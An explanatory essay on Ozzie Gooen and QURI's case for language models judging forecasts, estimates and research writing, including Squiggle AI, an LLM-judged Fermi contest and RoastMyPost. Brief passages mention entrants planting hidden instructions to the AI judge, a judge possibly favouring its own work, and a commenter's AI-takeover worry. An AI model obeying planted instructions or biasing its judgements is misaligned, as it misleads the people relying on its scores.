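# Ozzie Gooen and QURI's case for language models as evaluators of reasoning, research and forecasts

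## Who Gooen and QURI are, and the argument they make

Ozzie Gooen is a software developer and researcher who works on forecasting and on what he calls epistemics, the practices by which people and systems come to accurate beliefs. In 2019 he founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that built tools for estimating uncertain quantities. From 2023 he argued that large language models (LLMs) could take over much of the work of judging estimates, research writing and forecasts. LLMs are AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that learn from text and produce text in reply to a prompt.

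His first tool of this kind was Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges instead of single numbers. A user who thinks a job will take between three and eight weeks enters that range, and the software runs thousands of random trials (the Monte Carlo method) to work out what all the ranges imply for the total. Gooen quit his job in 2015 to build it and announced it on 30 December that year on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He was already using it to decide when to leave for meetings and to rebuild a published estimate of a British politician's influence. In an interview for Online Journalism Blog's *A new data journalism tool* (2016), he said he had come to the problem from engineering. He explained that people cannot optimise business, political and personal decisions as engineers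 optimise a machine, because the uncertainty is so much greater. Making that uncertainty easy to handle seemed to him "the first step towards more general and powerful decision systems".

QURI continued that programme. It released Foretold, a prediction registry, in October 2019, and in August 2022 opened early access to Squiggle, a programming language for estimates in which a quantity can be a probability distribution. According to the EA Forum topic page *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*, QURI had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund by June 2022. The staff stayed very small: Nuño Sempere did research for a few years, Slava Matyuhin then worked on Squiggle as an engineer, and in the last year Gooen worked mostly alone. Its products from that last period used language models directly. Squiggle AI (January 2025) uses a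 model to write estimates, and RoastMyPost (December 2025) uses models to check blog posts and research.

On 19 June 2026 Gooen announced that QURI was moving into maintenance mode, with no new software or research. He wrote that compute budgets had constrained him and that he had grown more concerned that very powerful AI could arrive soon. Google DeepMind had offered him work on AI safety, which he judged to have a higher expected value than continuing at QURI. Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub (the site for sharing Squiggle models) and RoastMyPost will stay online, with enough money to maintain them for at least four years. Foretold and Metaforecast, which had not worked for some time, are closing. Gooen remains president of the board, but QURI has no full-time employees. In the comments he added that raising money had never been easy and that two funders interested in the area had each closed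 their programmes fairly quickly.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model asked to score, rank or criticise a piece of work, or to decide the outcome of a question. A user or program puts the work and some criteria into the prompt, and the model returns a number or a verdict, usually with reasons. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes a large example from 2025. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave four models 1,220 papers from 110 economics journals. They told each model to act as a reviewer for a leading journal, choose a recommendation on a six-point scale from definite rejection to acceptance as it stands, and rate the paper out of ten for originality, rigour, scope and impact. A judge like this returns a score whether or not it has followed the argument, and the score may reflect the tone or complexity of the prose. Another group,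 working with a collection of withdrawn papers, found that top reasoning models performed best, but still recommended human oversight.

Gooen was already calling evaluation "a really major application for LLMs" in a conversation with the researcher Misha Yagudin published in January 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT's release. He imagined automatically scoring every post and comment on the EA Forum for how well-written it was, how likely it was to hold up under scrutiny, and how inflammatory it was. He wanted the same for Twitter and the media, though he acknowledged that people would disagree about what such scores should look like. He had also tried a small version, asking a model to name ten attributes of an intellectual and then grade people on each. Donald Trump got very low marks, and most of the intellectuals Gooen could think of got very high ones. Grades that separate one extreme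 case from nearly everyone else are not yet of much use, and Gooen said at the time that the idea would need work.

In June 2024 Gooen outlined a more general scheme in *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics*, a post he described as a rough brainstorm. He defined an epistemic process as a set of procedures for doing analysis, often on uncertain topics. One journalist working alone would count, and so would a repeatable arrangement of many people and programs. In an LLM-based epistemic process (LEP), language models do most or all of the work, though he expected that they might start with a tenth of it and gradually take on more. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around the model that supplies prompts, fixed steps, searches, storage and error checks.

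Gooen expected these systems to supply forecasts inside other software, for example to estimate how long a project will take or to handle edge cases in insurance, rather than to compete in forecasting tournaments. He expected this because tournaments and prediction markets (where people bet on events, so that the price works as a probability) exist largely to motivate competitive humans, while a model can forecast on request without a prize. He argued that people would make fewer foreseeable mistakes if they could foresee more.

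### The premises, and how well they hold

Gooen starts by claiming that language models can carry out all or almost all parts of a conventional analysis: writing forecasting questions, resolving them (deciding how they came out), gathering data, interviewing experts, forecasting, drawing charts, and tailoring the result to a particular reader. He adds that "can be automated" does not mean that anyone can do it easily, cheaply or to a high standard. The post splits the work into thirteen components and proposes tests for many of them. The test for numerical modelling is how well a system can estimate a quantity within a fixed number of model calls. For Fermi estimates, which are rough answers built by multiplying or adding simpler guesses, he suggests trying several very different approaches and combining the answers.

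When he wrote this in mid-2024, forecasting was the doubtful item on the list, and the first premise depended partly on models improving. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that the models of 2023 forecast about as well as chance and were overconfident. Crowds of models, like crowds of people, tend to be more accurate than their members, and Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that a crowd of models could rival human forecasters. Newer models have since replaced the ones behind these results.

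More of the argument rests on a second claim, that models are easier to study than people. Gooen argues that results are reproducible because a model does not change over time, and if its maker updates it, researchers can treat the update as a separate version. Similar inputs give the same outputs if the random seed is fixed. Ten researchers can study one model at once, or run it 500 times in parallel, and nobody has to worry about embarrassing it with a public evaluation. Researchers can also modify a model one change at a time and control what it knows. This control helps when testing a forecasting method on past events, which requires forecasters who don't know the outcome. Researchers can't erase a person's memory, but they can partly get the same effect by restricting a model's data. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), a Forethought essay that lists Gooen's post among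 earlier work, also argues that controlling what an AI has seen allows reproducible experiments on which ways of reasoning work best.

Reproducibility is the weakest of these. A model stays fixed as long as somebody keeps its weights, the numbers that training produced. But most of the strongest models run on their makers' servers, and the makers retire them. In the 2023 conversation, Yagudin mentioned using text-davinci-003 as a source of knowledge. OpenAI switched that model off in January 2024, five months before Gooen published his premises, so outsiders can no longer rerun an experiment that used it.

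The same prompt also doesn't reliably produce the same answer. A model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random. Fixing the random seed removes most of that variation. But on a shared server, tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what other requests the machine is handling, may still change which fragment is picked when the probabilities are close. One different word early in a chain of reasoning can then lead to a different conclusion. Rewording the prompt or changing the model makes the answers vary more. In a December 2025 summary on QURI's website, Gooen wrote that outputs "vary substantially across models, prompts, and simulated perspectives", and proposed sampling that variation with a method he called opinion fuzzing.

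Web search adds another difficulty because its results change. A system that searches on Monday and again on Friday reads different pages, and a rerun a year later may find an old article that its editors have updated with the outcome. Forethought reports that keeping such leaks out is surprisingly hard in practice. Halawi and colleagues did this by using only a small number of websites whose dates they could establish, which excluded most of the web.

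The remaining advantage is weaker than Gooen's list suggests, but still useful. An experimenter who stores the weights, the prompts and the pages the search returned can run the process again and expect a similar spread of answers, though not necessarily the same answer each time. A panel of experts can't be rerun this way. Gooen's proposals partly allow for these limits on repeatability. He suggests averaging 20 runs of a process when a single verdict matters, and he asks for "portable" LEPs, which come in fixed versions that researchers can share.

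### Standard systems as baselines

Gooen complains that the quality of human forecasting is hard to measure. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01. But someone who answers easy questions will score well even without skill, each tournament draws a different population, and organisers seldom record how many hours people spent.

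A standard LEP would give everyone something to measure against. The new system and the baseline forecast the same questions, on the same data, at the same time, and the figure of interest is the average difference between their scores. If the baseline gives question i a probability bᵢ, the new system gives it fᵢ, and the outcome is oᵢ, then over N questions the new system's advantage is

(1/N) Σ [(bᵢ − oᵢ)² − (fᵢ − oᵢ)²].

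Suppose the baseline gives an event a 70% chance, the new system gives it 90%, and the event happens. The new system's advantage on that question is 0.09 − 0.01, or 0.08. Because both systems answer the same questions, an easy set does less to inflate the new system's measured skill.

Gooen saw other uses for a cheap baseline, even an inaccurate one. Manifold, a prediction market site, opens its questions at 50%, and a simple LEP could supply a better starting number. People could also use a standard system to check every publicly stated estimate, or every assumption in a financial model, and flag the surprising ones for review. He thought these systems could also settle subjective forecasting questions, where human judges have quirks that forecasters find hard to predict.

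This is a sensible way to direct attention, and it requires little of the model, but it is easy to expect too much of it. When an estimate differs from the baseline, the baseline may be the one that is wrong, and an overconfident baseline will make careful estimates look suspect. If the new system and the baseline run on the same underlying model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, which the comparison cannot reveal. A baseline also has to stay fixed to serve as a standard, but a fixed baseline becomes outdated and so easier to beat each year. Gooen's example is that GPT-4 with web search might guess America's 2025 economic output decently in 2024, but would do worse in 2030 at guessing the figure for 2031, because its background knowledge would be so old. He thought a simple numerical correction, perhaps a linear one, might fix this, but he offered no data to support it.

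### The objection from verifiability

Gooen widened the claim in February 2025 in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, where he argued that existing technology, with the right software around it, could do the work of strategists, policy analysts and public intellectuals. Such systems would address questions like which public companies would gain most by firing their chief executives. He thought the human standard in this work was low.

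Gooen gives two responses to the objection that AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and that nobody can check an answer about a chief executive that way. The first is that programming is only partly checkable. Models have also got better at writing code that is simple, well documented and easy to maintain, though no automatic test settles those qualities. The second is that strategic judgement can be tested to some extent. One can ask a system to predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberating, have it play a strategy-heavy game such as Civilization 5, or score its forecasts. Lighter checks include looking for contradictions, comparing the answers of larger and smaller models, and asking for detailed reasons for any unexpected claim.

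The first response is the better one. The tests in the second mostly replace the hard question with an easier one. A game of Civilization has a winner and a forecast comes true or doesn't, so both can be checked, and the sceptic has already granted the checkable cases. A system that perfectly predicts what experts will say will also repeat their errors. The disagreement depends on whether skill on these tests carries over to questions with no answer key, and Gooen gives reasons to hope that it does but no evidence.

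A commenter, Sanjay, raised a more practical form of the point, that if people cannot test such answers, they may never gain enough confidence to use them. Gooen agreed that testing was difficult and said that people should be about equally suspicious of most humans. He expected that once tests existed, the best AI systems would get mediocre results and most prominent humans would refuse to take them. He said a decent future system should be able to show that it forecasts across many fields about as well as users of the forecasting site Metaculus who spend ten hours on a question, rarely contradicts itself, seldom invents facts, and discloses any conflicts of interest. It should also come with a prediction of how well its judgements will hold up against better systems in 10 to 40 years.

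That last item connects to a scheme he described in a discussion on LessWrong, a forum with close ties to effective altruism. An AI or a person recommends a strategy today. Everyone agrees that in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator then available will score it, and forecasting systems predict that score in the meantime. The score provides a check on a judgement that could not otherwise be verified, but only if the future evaluator deserves the trust.

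### Other objections, and the question of who would listen

A commenter on the 2024 post doubted that models would help with unprecedented decisions, and gave an example. Washington has tried for two decades to get a foreign government to sign an agreement, and a forecast puts the chance at 10% for the coming year. A new ambassador then tries a new approach. She meets every member of the parliament and says the United States will owe them if they support the agreement. It is signed a year later. The forecast didn't help, because the useful step was inventing the option. Gooen asked for a concrete task on which humans would beat models. The commenter suggested having forecasters compare a set of options, some from people and some from models. Gooen granted that some human invention would be hard to beat for some time, but held that much strategic work is more generic, and that forecasting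 systems are useful even if they don't generate ideas. That seems right, but it narrows the claim from automating strategy to automating the assessment of strategies that somebody has already thought of.

A commenter on LessWrong raised another worry, suggesting that strategic ability might be the last thing an AI needs before it can take over the world, so work on it would hasten the danger. The commenter preferred a more passive system with enough authority to replace academia as the main validator of knowledge. Gooen thought this picture was too simple. He expected strategic skill to arrive piece by piece and bring modest gains, and guessed that a company with a 10% better strategist might become perhaps 5% more effective per year. The systems he had in mind could be slow and expensive, and could work as tools with little power to act. His reply depends on whether these guesses about how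 AI will develop are right.

In both posts he suggests, as a further safeguard, that developers should use each improved system to decide whether the next improvement is wise. This assumes that the system is already good at judging its own effects, which is the ability in doubt, and that developers would stop if it advised them to.

Gooen expected the change to be gradual and usually compared it to the development of self-driving cars, as he did in the 2023 conversation and both later posts. Driver assistance was useful long before full autonomy, and people relied on it more as it improved. Similarly, models would first help with research and fact-checking, then with drafts and analysis. On this view, the question is what share of the work models do, not when they will surpass humans. QURI's own software is at an early stage of this progression. *Announcing RoastMyPost* describes the tool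 as decent at polishing drafts and catching basic errors, and says that uses needing high confidence are still an aspiration.

Gooen also wrote in 2025 that few people care about high-quality intellectual work. He said that the most popular intellectuals are better at marketing than at analysis, and that accurate forecasts often go unread even when they are relevant to a decision. In his view, bad decisions often come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, when somebody has already recommended the right course and been ignored. He guessed that a company that improves its overall strategy by 20% might add 0.5% to its profits. Yagudin had made a similar point in 2023, when he said that companies had been slow to adopt prediction markets partly because people dislike having their decisions overridden. Forethought is more hopeful. Its essay argues that scoring a model's forecasts requires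 less cultural change than scoring a professional's, because people already measure AI systems numerically.

Gooen uses the point about demand to explain why the field is neglected and why better AI analysts would not drastically change the world right away. The point counts equally against his own project, because if too few people are willing to act on good analysis, making analysis cheaper does not solve that problem.

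### Scaffolding or better models

Gooen's 2024 post lists ways the work could go wrong. The first is that projects in the area "will fail to make an impact", which he considered the most likely failure. He wrote that companies would take the obvious opportunities, and that if the models improved much faster than the software around them, the only useful work might be that of the large AI laboratories. The list also includes authoritarian governments using better forecasts to control their people and AI companies using them to build AI faster.

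Whether that would happen depended on who would solve practical problems with the models, outside developers or the companies that make them, and Gooen left this open. For example, a model is slow if it rewrites a whole long document to make a few changes. An outside developer can build scaffolding that has the model list only the changes and then applies them with ordinary code. But if the company that makes the model solves the problem inside its own system, the developer's work becomes redundant. Gooen thought ambitious LEPs would need a lot of scaffolding, and he acknowledged its drawbacks. It is expensive to build, and he did not expect anyone to build it well for a prize of less than $50,000. It also tends to concentrate users in one or two systems. And scaffolded systems are hard to study because they change often and may offer no way back to an earlier version. This last drawback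 weakens his second premise, because more ambitious processes lose more of the reproducibility that was supposed to set models apart from people.

Forethought leaned further towards relying on the models. Its essay cites the "bitter lesson", that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. It warns that this tendency and commercial investment could both swamp such projects. It predicts that future forecasting systems will drop the hard-coded sequence of steps and move freely between kinds of evidence. It recommends work that benefits from more computation, such as having models write and resolve large numbers of forecasting questions, and suggests that some projects might do better inside the leading AI companies.

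By June 2026 Gooen had partly come to the same view, at least about his own tools. Asked under the maintenance announcement why Squiggle had never become a business, he said the market was small and he had mainly wanted to help altruistic researchers. He also doubted that Squiggle could now support a large company, because language models had become much more powerful and had changed the trade-offs around decision tools.

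## Squiggle AI: having a language model write and check estimates

Squiggle, QURI's programming language, does arithmetic with quantities that nobody knows exactly. QURI introduced it with an old puzzle, the number of piano tuners in New York City. A shortened version of the program fits in four lines:

```
population = 8.1M to 8.4M
shareWithPiano = 0.002 to 0.01
pianosPerTuner = 2k to 50k
population * shareWithPiano / pianosPerTuner
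```

In Squiggle, the word "to" between two numbers creates a probability distribution. "8.1M to 8.4M" means the author is 90% confident that the population lies between those figures, with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. When both numbers are positive, Squiggle uses a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values.

The last line multiplies and divides whole distributions. Using the end of each range that makes the answer smallest gives 0.3 tuners, and using the opposite ends gives 42. But the three inputs are unlikely to all be at these extremes at once. If they are independent, the 90% range for the answer is about 0.6 to 22, with a median near 4. Most of that spread comes from the third line, so finding out how many pianos a tuner looks after would narrow the range most.

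### From a question to a program

QURI found that even skilled experts struggled to program in Squiggle and often made mistakes. Squiggle AI, released in January 2025, takes a question in plain English and has a language model write the program. QURI built it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Squiggle is a young language that Claude had little information about, so the software sends Claude about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) describing it. The software then splits the work into four steps, each with its own instructions, because models tend to miss parts of a very long prompt.

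Claude first drafts the program and includes some tests of the results. The software runs the program, and if it fails, Claude repairs the code until it runs. Claude then checks the resulting numbers and revises the program if a test fails or a result seems suspicious. A documentation step tidies the code and explains the variables. Users choose how many times to repeat the revision and documentation steps, and can skip them. In informal testing, more repetitions helped up to a point.

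Only bug fixing relies on a check outside the language model, namely whether the program runs. The same model that generated the guesses used as inputs also checks whether the results look suspicious, so a badly wrong input can pass if it leads to a plausible-looking answer.

At launch, a workflow cost between $0.10 and $0.35. Most took 20 seconds to 3 minutes and produced 100 to 200 lines of code. QURI later switched to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could write about 500 lines, and then offered a choice of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. In initial testing, the last three wrote better code, but that doesn't show that their estimates were more accurate.

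### Notre-Dame or mosquito nets

One launch example asked whether restoring Notre-Dame cathedral or donating to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for mosquito nets, is more cost-effective as charity. The program measured both in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction. It estimated that $1 billion would buy about 8 million QALYs through AMF and about 9,000 through the cathedral:

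AMF: $1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = $125 per QALY

Notre-Dame: $1,000,000,000 ÷ 9,000 ≈ $111,000 per QALY

AMF comes out almost 900 times better. A reader can find the assumptions quickly because the core calculation is only 12 lines long, but still has to check them.

On the malaria side, the charity evaluator GiveWell lists three questions that were central to one of its grants for nets: how far nets reduce malaria cases, how many children in the area catch malaria and die of it, and how long the nets keep working. The estimate also depends on the value put on a life. If preventing a young child's death counts as 40 to 60 QALYs, $125 per QALY implies $5,000 to $7,500 per death prevented, which a reader can compare with published figures. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025) describes a $96 million grant for nets. With $1 billion, more than ten times as much, the later money would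 probably have to go to places where nets do less good.

The cathedral's 9,000 QALYs come from tourism and equal about 3.3 million days of full health. Spread over 300 million visits (assuming ten million a year for 30 years), that is 16 minutes per visit. A reader might think this too low or too high, and would also have to ask what the tourists would have done instead and what the building is worth to worshippers and to people who never go.

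The ranking can stay the same even if the estimates are far off. If the malaria figure is ten times too high and the cathedral figure ten times too low, AMF is still about nine times better. A more serious objection is that health units may be the wrong way to value a cathedral, which more accurate estimates would not fix.

### The evidence from users

Gooen, the tool's main user, reported that building an estimate used to take him 2 to 3 hours and now took 10 to 30 minutes. About 20 people attended three workshops, where participants strongly preferred Squiggle AI to writing the code themselves. In the months before launch, 30 people outside the team ran 168 workflows, or between five and six each on average. QURI advises running every question two to four times, so they may have averaged only about two questions each.

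These figures show that the tool saved its maker time and that some people tried it, but not whether its estimates were any good. QURI had no quantitative measure of quality, partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most projects, and it had not set up formal evaluations because they can be complex and expensive.

Comments on the LessWrong copy of the launch post, *Introducing Squiggle AI*, were friendly but mixed. One user tried to recreate some risk charts and found Squiggle AI slower and more frustrating than asking Claude directly. Gooen replied that the tool suits fairly specific uses, mainly cost-effectiveness estimates without complicated functions. Another user asked it about a field that only a roommate knew well, and liked how easily the layout let the roommate contribute expertise.

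### Overconfidence

QURI warned users not to trust the default distributions or key assumptions. It reported that outputs were often highly overconfident, despite warnings in the prompts, and often left out important considerations. Different runs also often produced very different results. In one launch example, Squiggle AI estimated the social benefit a teenager gets from smoking at $500 to $2,000 a year, a range QURI called clearly overconfident.

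Runs can also agree and still be wrong. A LessWrong reader asked about the European Union's rule that plastic bottle caps must stay attached to their bottles. Gooen ran the question several times, and gave some runs background research from the search tool Perplexity because Squiggle AI could not search the web. Those runs agreed on a cost of about €5.1 billion and a gain of 30 to 3,000 QALYs. Even at €150,000 per QALY, the top of that range is worth only €450 million, so on these estimates the rule costs far more than it gains. Gooen thought this reasonable as a first pass. But Claude had guessed the QALYs directly instead of calculating them from smaller estimates, and Gooen called the result "wildly overconfident" if it was supposed to include sea life.

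Researchers have since measured the problem by asking language models for ranges and counting how often the true answer falls inside. None of them tested Squiggle AI, but its programs take the same kind of ranges as inputs. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, on Fermi questions from a school science competition. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely changed the result. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges 64%.

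Later models are still overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Squiggle AI had adopted, by asking them to estimate statistics on health, personality and jobs. Their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and longer reasoning did not consistently help. Web search, which Gooen described as one of the main additions he was considering, made Claude Sonnet's estimates worse in a small preliminary trial.

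Results were better in *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), where models could search a store of news articles before forecasting 1,000 quantities. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, and those of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 79% of the time. Newer generations of models generally did better. But in *CausalDS* (2026), which tests how well models estimate causal effects from data, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges contained the true value only 46% of the time.

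Splitting a question into parts does not remove this kind of overconfidence. If the inputs are independent and multiplied together, as in the piano example, and every range is too narrow by the same factor on a logarithmic scale, the range for the answer is too narrow by that factor too. If errors follow a bell curve on that scale, a 90% range that contains the true value only 68% of the time should be about 1.65 times as wide. Widening the range for every piano input by this amount changes the answer from 0.6–22 tuners to about 0.2–72. The true uncertainty may be even larger if the inputs share a mistake.

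Epstein and colleagues and Hobor and colleagues both largely corrected the ranges afterwards with conformal prediction. This method uses questions with known answers to measure how much wider the ranges should have been to contain the intended share of answers, then widens new ranges accordingly. It works if the new questions resemble the old ones. Cost-effectiveness estimates rarely have known answers, so QURI could not have calibrated its final results this way, but it could have tried the method on inputs that people can look up, such as populations and prices.

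### What makes a mathematical model good

Before the launch, Gooen (2024) set out in *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs* what such a tool should aim for. He used "mathematical models" mainly to mean Fermi estimates and similar but more complex calculations. He named four features and six benefits that follow from them, and discussed how far each could be evaluated.

| | What it means | How to evaluate it |
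|---|---|---|
| **Features** | | |
| Accuracy | Estimates close to the truth | Compare with known answers |
| Dimensionality | Estimates for many cases, such as any company in any year | Score the answers; the choice of variables is harder to judge |
| Interpretability | A person can follow the reasoning | Partly by formal tests, mostly through work with users |
| Customizability | Users can change the assumptions | User feedback |
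| **Benefits** | | |
| Coverage | One model answers many questions | Score together with accuracy |
| Modularity | Other models can reuse the parts | Probably no direct test needed |
| Personalization | Results fit a particular person or set of beliefs | As for coverage, with questions about individuals |
| Auditability | Outsiders can check the work | Difficult; language models could at least give grades |
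| Ancillary discoveries | Useful insights besides the answer | User feedback |
| Privacy | Users need not reveal sensitive inputs | Mostly a matter of where the language model runs |

Gooen thought accuracy was arguably the most important item. It is also the easiest to measure, though only on questions with clear answers. His proposed baseline was a language model reasoning in ordinary prose, which he said often gives surprisingly good estimates. A formal model takes more time and money, so it has to improve on that baseline enough to justify them. Comparing the two would have been the most informative test of Squiggle AI, but QURI had not done this when the tool came out.

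The essay also suggests that a mathematical model's output can be used to partly assess the model's accuracy. Suppose an intuitive guess has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, and the model gives 46 with a standard deviation of 15. Gooen reads the smaller spread as a sign that expected accuracy may have improved, provided the method's uncertainty is calibrated.

The inference is sound if both estimates are calibrated, because the standard deviation then describes the typical size of the error, and halving it from 30 to 15 cuts the expected squared error from 900 to 225. But suppose only the intuitive guess was calibrated. If the mathematical model's standard deviation is too small by a factor of two, the gain disappears. If it is too small by a factor of three, the real standard deviation is 45, and the guess was better. For comparison, the best result in Hobor and colleagues' study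 was 95% ranges that contained the true value 44% of the time, which makes them too narrow by a factor of about 3.4.

If the guess and the model are equally overconfident, the one with the narrower spread is still more accurate on average. But *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak relationship between language models' confidence and their accuracy. Gooen suggested using the spread to filter or combine generated models, but with outputs like those in *OpenEstimate*, a filter could favour the most overconfident ones.

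A safer method is to score ranges against known answers. The interval score, which Qin and Andriushchenko use in a logarithmic form, is the width of a range plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the range. In Gooen's example, the 90% ranges run from about 1 to 99 for the guess and from 21 to 71 for the model. If the true value is 60, the guess scores 99 and the model 49. If it is 80, the guess still scores 99, but the model scores 236.

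### The $300 Fermi Model Competition

In February 2025, QURI tried using a language model to judge estimates. In *$300 Fermi Model Competition*, Gooen (2025) offered a $300 prize for an interesting and informative Fermi estimate, made with or without AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each entry from 0 to 10 on four criteria, and QURI averaged the scores from three runs. Surprise counted for 40% of the total, while relevance to the effective altruist and rationalist communities, robustness, and model quality counted for 20% each.

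QURI published the judging prompts, so entrants could see what Claude would look for. To discourage them from writing for the scores, the human team could deduct up to 100% of an entry's score, though it expected most penalties to be between 10% and 40%. The team would penalise hidden instructions to the judge and high-scoring entries that people could not understand. Each person could enter three times.

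A commenter, WilliamKiely, objected that an extreme answer may only mean the estimate is wrong. Gooen replied that a surprising but poor entry would do badly on the other criteria and end up mediocre. But under the weights, such an entry could still outscore a sound but predictable one. An entry with 10 for surprise and 3 for everything else gets 5.8, while one with 2 for surprise and 7 for everything else gets 5.0.

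The surprise score decided the result. QURI first named kairos_ as the winner, by a narrow margin. A participant then found an error in the calculations, and the corrected surprise score put dmartin80 first. Gooen paid kairos_ $100 as a second prize. The winning entry estimated that climate migration could produce nearly 300,000 additional patents, worth about $148 billion, over 30 years. dmartin80 had developed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model that judged it, and the rules did nothing to prevent a model from favouring its own kind of work. The team saw no gaming at a cursory glance and applied no penalties.

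Another commenter, Arepo, asked for examples of language models improving Fermi estimates. Arepo had found it hard to get any credences (degrees of belief, stated as probabilities) out of them, "let alone convincing ones". Gooen answered that much of the difficulty in a Fermi estimate is making an early model and finding ways to break the problem down, and that language models were very good at this. He may well be right, but he defended the structure of the estimates without addressing the doubt about the numbers.

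One group of entrants relied on Squiggle AI for both. Members of ALLFED, a nonprofit that plans for global catastrophes, asked it to compare two ways of keeping essential workers safe in an extreme pandemic. They supplied no figures. It estimated that research and planning would be 34 times as cost-effective as stockpiling protective equipment, with a range of 8.5 to 140. When they told it to count only philanthropic money, the estimate rose to 47 and the range narrowed to between 23 and 100. The entrants found the generated numbers reasonably sensible, and noted that an expert's figure of $20 billion for a US stockpile fell within the program's range of $4 billion to $20 billion. That figure is at the very top of the range, however, and 23 to 100 is a very narrow range for the relative chances that two untried plans would prevent the collapse of civilisation.

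## RoastMyPost: having language models check research writing

RoastMyPost, which QURI released in December 2025, uses language models to evaluate writing. A user pastes in a document or links to a public post, chooses from a list of evaluators, and usually gets comments beside the text within one to five minutes. According to *Announcing RoastMyPost*, the tool works best on documents of 200 to about 10,000 words that make factual claims and have simple formatting. It is free and open source, and users can add their own evaluators, for example to enforce a house style.

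### How the checks work

Most evaluators follow a fixed sequence of steps. The software splits the document into chunks and checks each one separately, running many checks at once to save time. Almost all the model calls go to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but web searches go to Perplexity. Unlike most evaluators, the EA Epistemic Auditor gives the model the whole post with one simple prompt and returns a few comments and a score.

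| Evaluator | Method | Limits Gooen lists |
|---|---|---|
| Fact Check | Searches with Perplexity, then judges the claim | Often wrong for lack of context; often limited to narrow disputes; cost restricts the number of claims it checks |
| Fallacy Check | Looks for errors from a simple list of types, then filters its own comments | Too critical; sometimes misses key context; no web search; expensive |
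| Forecast Check | Turns a stated forecast into a question, makes its own forecast and flags large differences | Handles only yes-or-no forecasts given as percentages, which are rare in blog posts; little context; very simple prompt |
| Math Check | Calculates with a software library, and asks the model if that fails | Mainly simple arithmetic; doesn't always run where it would help most |
| Link Check | Asks each website whether the page exists | Many sites block automated requests; doesn't check that the page is relevant |
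| EA Epistemic Auditor | Reads the whole post and gives a score | No web search; at most five comments; still rough |

The maths and link checks depend least on the model's judgement, because ordinary code does most of the checking. They also establish the least; for example, a link to a real page on the wrong subject passes. The forecast check applies Gooen's 2024 idea of comparing published estimates with a standard forecast, so a flag may only mean that the standard forecast is wrong.

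QURI also tried agents, in which the model's output determines the next step, such as whether to search again. It found them much slower and more expensive for small gains, and kept only a small one, in the maths check. Fixed steps are also easier to test, because a developer can run one alone and check its output. But a fixed workflow can't put extra effort into a difficult claim.

Gooen thought the tool was ready for polishing drafts and flagging possible errors for human review. He considered two other uses still aspirational: research organisations using the evaluations to help decide what to publish, and authors linking to good evaluations as evidence of reliability, much as programmers display badges on their projects. He called the false-positive rate "significant", without giving a figure, and wrote that the results were not reliable enough to treat as publicly authoritative.

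### What users found

The most detailed public test came from Aidan Kankyoku, who commented on the announcement two days after the release. The tool flagged a sentence in the introduction to a post by Kankyoku as a hasty generalisation, although most of the post went on to support it. One flag asked for more context about a study, while another confirmed that the link in the same sentence provided it. The post described a view that most people hold and then criticised it, but the tool attacked that view as if it were Kankyoku's own. The Fact Check wrongly concluded that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimps.

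Gooen agreed that several of these checks were wrong. He said the Fallacy Check, which Kankyoku blamed for about 60% of the bad flags, was "definitely too aggressive", and suggested skipping it until he had toned it down. He defended the Fact Check by noting that it had confirmed most of the claims it investigated. Kankyoku replied that this was little help. A checker that confirms most true statements but rejects a few is useful only if it also finds false ones, and almost none of the flags Kankyoku opened warranted an edit.

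Other users did get real corrections. One ran the tool on a post about language models and found two mistakes: an extra "the" and a technical slip about which operations run in parallel. It also repeatedly flagged leaps of logic in the introduction that the second half of the post justified. Another user thought the tool was excellent at catching typos but found prompting Claude directly more useful overall.

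Other responses were favourable. David Reinstein, director of The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public, had found RoastMyPost useful both for posts and for assessing research, though the number of overlapping comments could be overwhelming. Aaron Bergman disagreed with one supposed fallacy it flagged but intended to keep using the tool. NickLaing promised to run every future post through it, apparently before having tried it, so that comment is better evidence of demand for such a tool than of its quality.

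All this comes from a handful of volunteers who chose their own documents and did not count errors systematically. Their complaints are consistent, though, and partly reflect Gooen's choice to concentrate on catching important errors. He assumed that too many flags were better than too few.

### Where the errors came from

Chunking may explain some of the false flags, since a model given only the introduction has no access to evidence that comes later. But in the last step of the Fallacy Check, the model is given the whole post and is meant to remove comments that don't hold up, and it kept these.

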